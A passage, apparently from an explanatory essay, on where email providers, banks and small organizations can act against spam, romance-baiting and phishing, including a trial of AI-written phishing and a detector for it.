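That position helps most against large campaigns. If one recipient in 500 reports a scam, and the provider blocks a domain after five reports, a sender who uses one domain reaches about 2,500 people before the block. A sender who buys a new $1 domain for every 100 emails will almost never get five reports on any one domain, and pays only an extra cent per email. To stop this sender, the provider has to connect the domains through something they share, such as the server behind their links.

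Banks are in a similar position because they handle the payments. Around 2010, three banks processed payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in a large collection of spam. A spammer could replace a domain for about a dollar, but getting a new merchant account could take days or weeks. Closing those accounts would have hurt spammers however well they wrote their messages. Closing merchant accounts would do less against romance-baiting, because victims pay in cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

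Attackers can also get around the provider. Romance-baiters soon persuade promising victims to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the first platform can't see the conversation. Others send phishing from inside an organization, where messages benefit from a colleague's reputation. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* cites an 11-month trial of this kind of attack on about 9,000 staff. AI-written emails worked as well as human-written ones, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details. The trial's researchers also built a detector that recognized 98.96% of the AI-written phishing emails, so a model that reads the text may be most useful to defenders when they can't trust the sender's reputation.

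Small organizations that run their own mail servers can download the same model as Google, but they see only their own mail. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues found many domains that seemed to have no effective protection against spam. Spammers seldom targeted any one of them, but together they had a significant number of users. A small organization can get much of a large provider's advantage by subscribing to a shared blacklist or moving its mailboxes to that provider.
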